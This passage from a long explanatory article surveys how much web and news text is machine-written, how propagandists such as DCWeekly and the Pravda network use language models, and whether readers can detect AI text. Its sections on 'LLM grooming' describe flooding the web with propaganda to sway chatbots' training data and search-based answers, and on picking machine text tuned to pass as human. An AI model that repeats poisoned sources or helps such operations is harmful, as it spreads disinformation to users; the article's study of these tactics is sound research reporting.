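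Old pages contain almost no machine text, so they can't be used to measure sensitivity, the share of machine text that a detector catches. The team measured it on collections of text known to come from models. Open Pangram caught 72 per cent of the machine-written texts in a large English collection, but only 36 per cent of those in other languages.

Visokay and colleagues then extended the correction to many small groups of pages, sorted by language, length, domain ending (such as .com or .gov) and how well other sites link to them. Their statistical model estimates each group's share of machine text together with the detectors' error rates, and weights the groups by their number of pages on the web. It also lets the error rates shift once after 2021, because both language models and the web have changed. They estimate the overall share of machine text at 23.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent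 interval from 22.9 to 24.4.

The uncertainty is larger than that interval. In other versions of the model that allow the one-off shift and let the share of machine text change over time, the estimate stays between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent. Without the shift it rises to 27.7 per cent, though that version fits the data much worse. In a pilot on a smaller sample, the researchers let the specificity drift continuously. Their estimates ranged from 9 to 22 per cent, and they could not tell from the data which approach was better. If Open Pangram has been getting worse at recognising human text, for example because people have begun to write like chatbots, part of the apparent rise is an error. The figure of about a quarter therefore depends on an assumption about how the detector's specificity has changed, which nobody can yet check directly.

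### Why two studies with the same detector disagree

Bestvater and colleagues used the same archive and detector as Visokay and colleagues, but their estimate is less than half as high. The gap is wider for pages entirely in English, for which Visokay and colleagues estimate 33 per cent, against 10 per cent for Bestvater and colleagues.

Correcting for detector errors explains only a little of this difference. The Pew Research Center reports the share of pages flagged, without that correction. Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of the pages sampled from before ChatGPT's release. With that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72 per cent, the correction raises a flagged share of 10 per cent to about 13 per cent.

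A bigger reason is that Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words, which excluded about 42 per cent of the pages Common Crawl had collected. They estimate that without this step the detector would flag between 13 and 19 per cent of English pages. That is still above 10 per cent, and the remaining difference may come from the score at which each team counted a page as machine-written.

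### How much comes from content farms

Where machine text appears gives some indication of why it was published, though nobody has sorted all of it by motive. Visokay and colleagues divided domains into six groups by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many others link to it and how well linked those are. In the best-linked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, about 12 per cent of pages contained machine text. In the least-linked group, the share was about 28 per cent. The two least-linked groups hold 71 per cent of all pages and account for 79 per cent of the growth since December 2021.

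Content farms on new domains would mostly belong to these groups, but so do a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. A salon that uses a chatbot to write its home page is not a content farm. A study by He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do. It also found signs of content farming. Many of the sites share an owner, and fewer of them than other sites try to keep visitors through subscriptions, so they seem to earn their money from single visits.

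NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a list of AI content farms. It lists a site if a substantial share of the content is machine-written, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and the content could pass for the work of people. A detector finds candidates, and analysts remove false positives. In March 2026 the list had 3,006 sites, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. NewsGuard links 358 of them to a pro-Russian influence operation.

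NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers, so it benefits when the problem looks urgent, but its criteria are strict and its count is best read as a minimum. Manach counted more than 15,000 sites, most of them French, which suggests that the count depends heavily on where somebody looks. Even so, the known farms are a tiny part of the web, since Common Crawl's map of links covers some 90 million domains. They probably account for only a small part of the web's machine-written text.

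### Machine-written articles in real newspapers

Established newspapers also publish some of this text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's commercial detector over 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had put online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1 per cent of the articles, 5.2 per cent as fully machine-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and machine text. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, but a competitor's detector agreed with Pangram's on 88 per cent of 1,000 test articles.

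AI use was most common at small newspapers. The detector flagged 9.3 per cent of their articles, compared with 1.7 per cent at papers with a circulation above 100,000. Rates also varied by topic, and were high for weather reports and low for coverage of war and crime. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

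In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in more than 40,000 news items published between 2020 and 2024. They counted an article as machine-written only if two of three detectors agreed. By that test, the machine-written share of opinion articles rose tenfold in local newspapers after ChatGPT's release, but much less at major news organisations. Some of the flagged broadcast and radio items were templates, such as weather forecasts, so detectors may also count automation that predates language models.

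An estimate that a quarter of web pages contain machine text does not measure how much of the web is misinformation. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled as machine-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human. They found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second, and the errors included made-up quotations. But they found no such errors in the other 59 machine-generated articles, and one wrong date does not make an article fake news. Propagandists can also write false stories by hand.

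### From published pages to readers

These counts measure how much text people publish. How much of it readers see depends on which pages they visit. PageRank allows a crude adjustment, because a domain's score corresponds to the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. In the data of Visokay and colleagues, the best-linked of the six groups has about 4 per cent of the pages but 30 per cent of that time. Weighting the groups by time instead of pages would lower the estimate from 24 per cent to somewhere between 16 and 21.

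Readers often find articles through a search engine. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the agency Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Its detector labelled 14 per cent of the articles as mostly machine-written, but only 7 per cent of those ranked first. The detector wrongly flags 4.2 per cent of human-written articles and misses 0.6 per cent of machine-written ones. If those error rates hold for search results, the corrected figures are about 10 and 3 per cent.

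Comparing the 14 per cent in search results with the half of new articles that are machine-written exaggerates how much Google filters out, because search results also include articles from before ChatGPT's release. Better evidence is that when both kinds of article appeared for the same search term, the human-written ones ranked higher on average. This may be because Google demotes machine text or because the sites that publish it are weak in other ways, such as having few links. Graphite did not measure how many people visited the articles.

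Bing seems to give readers less protection from machine-written sites. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) searched Bing for the titles of how-to articles and classified about 10 per cent of the sites in the top 20 results as mostly machine-written, compared with 4.3 per cent in a random sample of sites. The machine-written sites did not rank significantly lower than the others. In the larger study by He and Govindan, the share in Bing's results was 13.6 per cent, and about two-thirds of searches returned at least one such site. Demand Media built eHow on how-to questions, so these searches may attract more farmed text than others.

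None of these studies covers Google Discover or Facebook, where many content farms find their visitors. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login, and it misses most posts on the large social networks. One content farm article that does well on Discover may reach more people than 10,000 unread pages, yet it adds almost nothing to the machine-written share of the web.

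## How propagandists use machine-written articles

A propagandist can fill a website as cheaply as a content farm can, and doesn't need the site to make money. The site has to look like a real publication so that readers believe the few stories that matter to its sponsor, but the other articles can be ordinary news.

### DCWeekly before and after September 2023

The best-measured example is DCWeekly, which posed as an American news site. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it was part of a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November of that year, or about 94 a day. The journalists named on the site did not exist. The site mixed more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, with ordinary news. Tens of thousands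 of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that accused President Zelenskyy of buying luxury yachts.

Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied their articles word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. They changed little except mentions of the original source. From that day they used a language model to rewrite the articles, most of which now came from Fox News and Russian state media. The facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day.

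Some articles also contained stray notes from the model. One named GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as the writer. Others repeated instructions from the operators, for example to be cynical about the US government and NATO and to favour Republicans. The operators apparently used the model to choose stories too, since some notes included an importance score. A Fox News report about alleged abuses at the American tax authority scored 75.

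After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared against the busier period before that drop to avoid overstating the increase.

To measure the range of topics, they had software sort the articles' vocabulary into 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of topic i in the article. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues interpret as greater diversity, but this average measures how many topics a typical article mixes. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would still score 0.

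A second program, which scored how clearly each text mentioned a given subject, gives better evidence that coverage changed. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for mentions of Ukraine and Israel, so the war that began on 7 October does not fully explain them.

The researchers then tested whether the extra volume had made the articles less convincing. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults, who rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Website ratings differed by 0.012 on a scale from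 0 to 1, well within what chance would produce.

People at partisan outlets wrote the older articles, so in this test the model's rewrites did about as well as real propaganda. However, with only ten articles from each period, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

### What one site can prove

Wack and colleagues tested the rise in output with regression discontinuity, which fits a trend to the weekly number of articles on each side of a date and checks for a jump at that date. They found a clear jump, and stray notes from the model leave little doubt that the operators had started using it. The method cannot separate the model's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same week.

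The operators also switched to different sources, and they may have received more money or hired more staff. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such causes. A comparison with a similar site under the same management that had not adopted the model would have helped to separate these effects, but the study did not have one.

The operators may have changed sources because of the model. Copying already took almost no effort, so the model can't have saved them much writing. But before the switch, they could use only articles that already had the right slant, which limited them to a few partisan sites. A model could give that slant to almost any article and translate Russian ones into English, which would explain why both the output and the range of subjects grew.

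None of this measures how many people read the site. The rewritten articles probably served mainly as a backdrop, and the yacht story, which did reach a large audience, was carefully fabricated. Soon after the site was exposed in December, its operators set up similar sites posing as newspapers from other American cities.

### The problem of distribution

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was putting the result in front of people "in a way that seems credible". OpenAI's report that month, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found that the operations the company had shut down had gained no significant audience through its services.

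OpenAI compares operations using the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Nimmo devised it in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington.

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | one platform, within one community |
| 2 | several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | several platforms, with real users picking it up on more than one |
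| 4 | beyond social media, into established news outlets |
| 5 | to celebrities or politicians, who repeat or respond to it |
| 6 | to a change of policy or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

The scale ranks operations by the kinds of places their stories have reached, not by how many people read them or whether anyone believed them. A column in a tiny newspaper can put an operation in category 4, while a fake account with a million views may stay in category 2.

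According to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), most operations that OpenAI finds score 1 or 2. In one typical case, a network of accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) links the network to operators in China. OpenAI put the operation in category 1 because most of the posts drew little or no reaction and no large genuine account repeated the claim.

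In August and October 2026 the company described three operations that went further. All three worked through organisations or authors that appeared independent.

### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute presents itself as an expert community based in Israel. Its website publishes research papers and a "sovereignty index" that flatters Russia and criticises Western countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who promoted the institute.

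The model wrote posts about the institute's articles for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, along with replies to real Substack users. It also drew logos for a dozen Telegram channels. But it did not write the articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of them credited to the wrong people. The site credited a paper on migration, for example, to an Australian professor of food science. Some other texts seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One calls Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after a Slavic word for traffic light.

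The operators had little reason to generate scholarship when they could steal real papers, which, like DCWeekly's copied news, made a better disguise than anything the model was likely to write. The list of experts was also deceptive. One scholar on it told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, that she had no connection with the institute, and two others had died before it was founded. Brandt, in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, adds that at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts on the list had never heard of it.

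The institute says that it is a legitimate think tank and that other people's use of its publications does not prove coordination. OpenAI could not determine how the people who represented the institute in Israel were connected to the operators in Russia.

Few people saw the social media posts. The Telegram channels had larger audiences, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but only some of the channels mentioned the institute. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of category 3.

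### Invented journalists in real outlets

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers the other two. The company named the Iranian one Bogus Bylines. Its operators invented seven authors, most of them supposedly American, and offered their articles to small and medium-sized publications. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had a column in a small Florida newspaper warning Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran.

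The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, or about six a month, compared with DCWeekly's 94 a day. Their output was limited by how many editors accepted the articles, and the model helped mainly by supplying good English. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

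The total overstates how many editors the operation fooled, because it includes republished articles. "Hoskins" also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can publish without review. Middle East Monitor, a British site, is a stronger case. NPR reports that NBC News found at least 21 articles there by four of the invented authors.

The same operators also posted batches of comments in English and Persian on social media, so their articles and comments can be roughly compared. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the articles in category 4 and the comments in category 2. The comments usually got a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators made this look better in their internal reports by counting the views of the posts they had commented on.

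A fake account starts without followers or a reputation, and building either can take years. An outlet that accepts an article provides both immediately. Some of the outlets shared the articles on their own social media pages, and one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. If 1 per cent of them saw an article, it would reach about 20,000 people. They would see it under a name they already trusted, with no sign of who had sent it to the outlet.

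There is less evidence that people paid attention. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions, and follower counts don't show how many people read them. OpenAI closed the last of the accounts by August 2026, but the latest article it found dates from October, so articles were still being placed after the operators lost access to ChatGPT.

OpenAI could not identify the operators, who seemed to be running a campaign for a paying client. Its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that also looked like a marketing company's work and that came back after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier. Cheap text raises such a contractor's profit on each job, and a flattering report to the client may matter as much as real readers.

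Editors can also be fooled by invented authors who have no political purpose. In August 2025 the trade magazine Press Gazette reported that at least six publications, including Wired and Business Insider, had removed articles by a freelancer called "Margaux Blanchard", who seems not to have existed. Wired had published her feature about couples who married inside Minecraft. Its editors became suspicious when she could not give the details its payment system required, and they later admitted that the piece had not been properly fact-checked. She had also pitched another editor, Jacob Furedi, a story about a secret training site in a former mining town in Colorado, but he could find no trace of the town. The motive was apparently the fee, but a propagandist could use the same method. Wired has far more readers than most of the outlets that published "Hoskins".

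### Dark Clark

The Russian operation, which OpenAI called Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a think tank named the Social Research Center, which had an invented leader, "Mia Clark", and claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. The center hired local researchers, who wrote most of its material themselves and apparently did not know whom they were working for. Johnson reports that OpenAI considered the center the most complex front organisation it had disrupted in two and a half years.

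The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, which NPR reports were a minority of the work. In one fake recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it.

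The story that spread furthest began in Peru, where the operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority and persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, and a Polish one picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI put the operation in category 5, the highest rating it had given.

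NPR also reports that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their own reports are poor evidence of what they achieved. The press coverage and official denials are better evidence because outsiders can check them. OpenAI also sees only part of such operations. It can see what people do with ChatGPT but has to infer the rest, and an operation that uses another company's model may never appear in its reports.

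Machine-written text played a supporting part in all three operations. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's finding that the two in October "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". People still did the slow and expensive work, such as hiring researchers or winning over an editor. But The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI credited AI with making such work faster and more fluent, which could let a small team run more fronts at once.

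### Publishing for chatbots

Some propagandists may be trying to avoid the problem of distribution by reaching people through chatbots. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian sites unconnected with the Soviet newspaper. The network publishes almost nothing original. Software copies material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translates it into dozens of languages and publishes it. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human visitors and are awkward to use, the organisation suggested that the articles were meant for software rather than human readers. It called the practice "LLM grooming", after large language models.

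Such articles could affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers might collect them from the web as training text, which would make the model more likely to repeat their claims. The chatbot might also find them when it searches the web to answer a user's question, and base its answer on them and cite them.

The first route is hard to use on a large scale. If each article has 500 words, the network's 3.6 million articles a year come to about 2.4 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, so a year of those articles would have made up less than 0.02 per cent of the training text even if Meta had filtered none of them out. That share could still matter for a claim that hardly anyone else has written about.

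In March 2025 NewsGuard, the company that keeps the list of AI content farms, tested whether chatbots would repeat false claims the network had spread. It put 15 claims to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the false claim, and 56, or 12 per cent, linked to articles on the network's sites.

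Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in August 2025, found much lower rates. Across the four chatbots they tested, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation. Eight per cent referred to the network's sites, and in most of those the chatbot warned that the source was unreliable or the claim disputed.

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had promoted, and two of its three phrasings encouraged the chatbot to repeat them. Its test is a reasonable measure of how a chatbot responds to a hostile or misled user, but a poor guide to what most people see. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies that want to prevent such errors.

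Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the citations to data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. The network's articles appeared mostly when a question closely matched an obscure claim that reputable outlets had not covered, so the chatbot's search found little else to cite. If the sheer volume of articles were the cause, they should also have turned up in answers on well-covered subjects.

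Under this explanation, the network can still do harm, since a propagandist can create a void by inventing a claim. But the
number of articles, 3.6 million, matters less. A handful of pages may be enough to fill a void, and a million more would add little on a subject that Reuters has already covered. Few people are likely to ask about a claim that only the network has published, unless it has already spread some other way. Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, so the rates may be different now.

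## Whether readers can recognise machine-written text

The essayist Sarah Constantin read OpenAI's samples of GPT-2's writing in February 2019 and found that they looked normal when skimmed but absurd when read closely. One sample resembled a press release about the discovery of unicorns. A scientist names the animals after "their distinctive horn", but the next sentence calls them "four-horned". The text then suggests that unicorns might have arisen when a human met a unicorn, which cannot explain where the first unicorn came from. In a sample in the style of *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk.

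Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by what each writes, as long as the judges were "humans on autopilot". People who skim take in the style and a few evocative words, and GPT-2 got those right. Constantin, too, found a sample about Spanish history obviously absurd because the subject was interesting, while a sample about video games, a dull subject to Constantin, seemed unobjectionable.

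The essay ends with the hope that, if only focused reading reveals that a machine wrote a text, people might learn to notice when they are not concentrating. Readers who don't follow a passage tend to assume that it is true and that they have missed something, which Constantin calls "default to humility". The essay recommends that they "default to null" instead and treat the passage as if they had never read it. They would not conclude that the passage is false, but they would also disregard correct explanations that were too difficult for them to follow.

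Constantin's evidence was thin. OpenAI had picked the samples, and Constantin knew that a machine had written them. A few acquaintances who looked for flaws found none, but that is only an anecdote. Researchers have since run proper experiments, mostly with better models.

### Untrained readers

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, showed 780 people five texts each and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Readers who saw GPT-2's texts alongside human ones were right 57.9 per cent of the time. With GPT-3 the figure was 49.9 per cent, no better than chance. For local news articles alone, the figures were 57 per cent with GPT-2 and 51 per cent with GPT-3.

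The GPT-2 result supports Constantin, since most readers did little better than chance even though the model made detectable mistakes. But the researchers cut each text off soon after 100 words, which left less room for contradictions, and readers earned $1.25 for the whole task, so they had little reason to read slowly. Readers' comments mentioned grammar, spelling and style almost twice as often as meaning. Three kinds of brief training helped only slightly. The best, practice on three examples with explanations, raised overall accuracy to about 55 per cent, but accuracy on news rose by just two points.

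In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a machine had written profiles like those on job, dating and holiday rental sites. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50 and 52 per cent. Paying people for correct answers or telling them after each answer whether they were right made almost no difference.

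Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested material closer to propaganda. They had 13 models from 2019 to 2024 write openings of news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies, based on invented stories about British elections and politicians. Each of the 2,340 participants compared one model's texts with human ones. For nine of the models, participants took the texts for human work more than half the time. They did so 62 per cent of the time for Llama 3 and 59 per cent for Gemini, the best two, whose texts seemed more human on average than the real human ones. The items were only a sentence or two long, so careful readers had little to examine. Participants easily recognised messages in which a model refused the task, which resemble the stray notes that DCWeekly's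 operators left in their articles.

When participants mistook more of a model's texts for human work, they also mistook more human texts for machine work. Williams and colleagues attribute part of this to the study's design, because participants probably expected about half the items to be machine-written. They also think the pattern may be a sign that good machine text could undermine trust in honest human writing.

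Tests published in 2026 give similar results, though several used models that were already old. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people gave 2,318 ratings of news fragments and could not reliably tell human from machine text. About 98 per cent of the fragments were machine-written, so the comparison relies on very few human texts. The newest model used was GPT-4o, from 2024.

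Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, had a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the small model Gemma 3 revise real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. The 214 regular users of the site who judged which posts a machine had altered were right 49 per cent of the time. When in doubt, they assumed that a person had written the post. Revisions are harder to spot than articles that a model wrote from scratch, but content farms that rewrite other people's stories also start from human text.

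### Cues that mislead

In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, readers agreed with one another more than they would have by chance, so they must have shared some ideas about what machine text looks like. Many of these ideas were wrong. For example, readers tended to take grammatical mistakes as a sign of machine text, although the profiles written by humans contained more of them.

Nonsense and repetition were better cues. The researchers asked a separate group of 1,300 people whether the profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who had written them. When a profile was labelled machine-written if at least a third of its raters said yes, the label was right 58.8 per cent of the time. This partly supports Constantin's advice, because readers who looked at the meaning noticed things that readers trying to spot a machine missed. But the gain was modest. Raters found 13.6 per cent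 of the machine profiles nonsensical, compared with 9.6 per cent of the human ones.

Anyone who knows how readers judge text can also use that knowledge to deceive them. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles people would take for human, then used it to select machine-written profiles likely to pass. People judged 65.7 per cent of these to be human, compared with 51.7 per cent of the profiles that people had written.

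People still disagree about the signs of machine text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) compares the signs that students and Wikipedia editors look for. Students described machine writing as "weirdly friendly" but also as "overly formal", and one student mentioned both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors. Wikipedia's editors watch for a promotional tone, which stands out in an encyclopedia but would be normal in an advertisement. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) measured 284 features in the output of 30 models and found that many supposed signs depend on the kind of text. Measures of lexical richness (how varied the vocabulary is) were the most reliable, but readers can't easily judge these themselves.

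The signs readers rely on can also go out of date. Skilled readers in a 2025 study associated dashes with human writers. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), a reader who firmly believed that machines use more dashes mistook a human translation for a machine's. When readers in that study judged a single translation, they were right in 34 of 60 cases, not significantly better than chance.

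| Feature | What many readers conclude | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| grammatical mistakes | a machine wrote it | people make more of them |
| long words and unusual word pairs | a machine wrote it | more common in human profiles |
| first person and family stories | a person wrote it | equally common in both |
| contractions and slang | a person wrote it | some newer models use them often |
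| nonsense and repetition | a machine wrote it | somewhat more common in machine text from older models |

### Readers who can tell

Some people are very good at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave freelancers articles from publications such as the Associated Press and The New York Times, mixed with an equal number that a model had written to the same titles. Four freelancers who seldom or never used language models for writing caught 57 per cent of the machine-written articles but also flagged 52 per cent of the human ones. They rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five who often used language models for writing and editing caught 93 per cent and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent.

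The majority vote of these five readers was wrong on only one of 300 articles over five rounds. It stayed accurate when the researchers had a model paraphrase its own articles, and when they told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid the signs of machine writing that the readers had listed.

The five readers mentioned vocabulary in about half of their explanations, especially words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed formulaic sentences and quoted experts who all spoke the same way. One reader paid attention to names, which were a useful clue because 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles included an Emily or a Sarah.

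Individual readers were less accurate than their majority vote. One of the five took informal language as a sign of a human author and caught only 17 per cent of o1-pro's articles, then none of the disguised ones. Over all five rounds, members of the group caught an average of 87 per cent of machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of human ones. Suppose a reader with those average rates sees 1,000 newspaper articles, of which 90 contain machine text, roughly the share in American newspapers in 2025. The reader would flag 78 of those and 51 human articles, so about three in five flags would be correct. One of the inexperienced readers would flag more than 500 articles, and about one in ten of those flags would be correct, hardly better than picking articles at random.

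The study is also small, and the five were not a random sample. The researchers found one excellent reader and then recruited four people with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which is good evidence that such readers exist but doesn't prove that using a language model creates the skill. People who edit for a living may simply pay more attention to style.

Knowledge of a subject seems to help less consistently. In the studies that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews, specialists in several fields did little better than chance. University lecturers, for instance, recognised 57 per cent of machine-written academic texts and 64 per cent of human ones. Four physicists did better in Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues' *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), where they judged 32 one-page research proposals and correctly identified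 79 per cent of the machine-written ones and 72 per cent of the human ones. Their individual accuracy ranged from 59 to 88 per cent, and they often interpreted the same feature in opposite ways. One guessed that a proposal was machine-written partly because the two before it had seemed human.

These successes all involve models from 2024 and 2025, and the signs may not last. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that a commercial detector recognised 97 per cent of passages from models given only instructions, but 3 per cent of those from models trained further on books. Ordinary machine text still has recognisable patterns, since Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that the newest language models identify it about as well as specialised detectors do.

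### Who wrote it and whether it is true

Close readers could recognise GPT-2's text because it contradicted itself. When it gave an animal both one horn and four, for example, a reader could tell that something was wrong without looking anything up. A false article that is consistent has no such errors to notice. The French content farms' story that banknotes would disappear from October 2025 is easy to follow, but a reader couldn't tell whether it was true without checking another source, such as the central bank's website or a newspaper.

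Defaulting to null means treating a passage one doesn't understand as if one had never read it, so it doesn't help with machine text that the reader does understand. It is still sensible advice for reading nonsense, whoever wrote it. But later models contradict themselves much less often, so it now protects readers from machine text less than it did in 2019.

Even the five skilled readers judged the articles by how they were written, not by checking facts. Russell and colleagues did not study accuracy because it did not appear to be an important cue for these readers. The models had received little more than a title, a subtitle and a length, so they had to invent quotations, some of which sounded false. A content farm that has a model rewrite a real article can keep the real quotations, which removes this clue.

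Experiments that test judgements of authorship and truth separately show that people can recognise false claims even when they can't tell whether a human or a machine wrote them. In one by Spitale and colleagues, summarised by Williams and colleagues, 697 people read true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users, but they recognised 92 per cent of the humans' false tweets and 89 per cent of GPT-3's as false. They may have done so well because many people already know the usual false claims about these familiar subjects, whereas readers have no such knowledge of a newly invented event.

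*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a second study from the same group as *Can Humans Tell?*, tested 504 participants on both questions. People who spent more than 34 seconds on a text did better on both.

| | Up to 34 seconds | More than 34 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| correct about who wrote it | 47.8% | 56.4% |
| correct about whether it was true | 67.3% | 74.1% |

The difference fits Constantin's view of inattentive reading, but it doesn't show that slowing down makes people more accurate. The researchers did not control how long anyone read, and careful people may both read more slowly and judge better. Even the slower readers misjudged the truth of one text in four. Accuracy on false news fell by about ten points as people worked through up to 30 texts, while their ability to recognise machine text barely changed. That comparison is equally tentative because some people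 dropped out before the end.

Participants seem to have partly confused whether a text was true with whether a machine wrote it. They recognised machine-written text in 58.6 per cent of cases when it was false, but in only 44.6 per cent when it was true. One explanation is that people suspect a machine when a story seems wrong and assume a human author when it seems right.

People who considered themselves familiar with fake news were more inclined to suspect a machine but hardly more accurate. *Can Humans Tell?* did find that such people were better at identifying the source, but nearly all of its texts were machine-written, so anyone who always answered "machine" would have scored about 98 per cent.

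Readers can also be too trusting of ideas that a language model makes up. In one condition tested by Joos and colleagues, the model had to add an idea that was not in the original LinkedIn post. Readers could not verify the addition, yet they rated these posts as more trustworthy and transparent. The instruction also asked for a more engaging post, so the invented idea may not have caused the higher ratings, but it at least did not put readers off.

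Recognising machine-written text can still be useful where it is less accurate than human text. In the study of American newspapers, 41 of 100 machine-generated articles contained errors, compared with 5 of 100 human-written ones, so a reader who recognised the machine-generated articles would have good reason to check them first.

Out of every 1,000 articles in that study, about 52 were fully machine-generated and 909 were human-written. If the checked articles were typical, about 21 of the machine-generated articles and 45 of the human-written ones contained an error. Even a reader who recognised and rejected every machine-generated article would be left with roughly two-thirds of the faulty articles, not counting those of mixed authorship, and would have rejected about 31 in which the checkers found nothing wrong.

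On a propaganda site, whether a person or a machine wrote an article can be an even poorer guide to its reliability. DCWeekly at first copied articles by human writers, so a reader looking for machine text would have had no warning. The same reader would have noticed the articles that the site later rewrote by machine, although most of them kept the facts of a real news story.

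## Reading news by the headline

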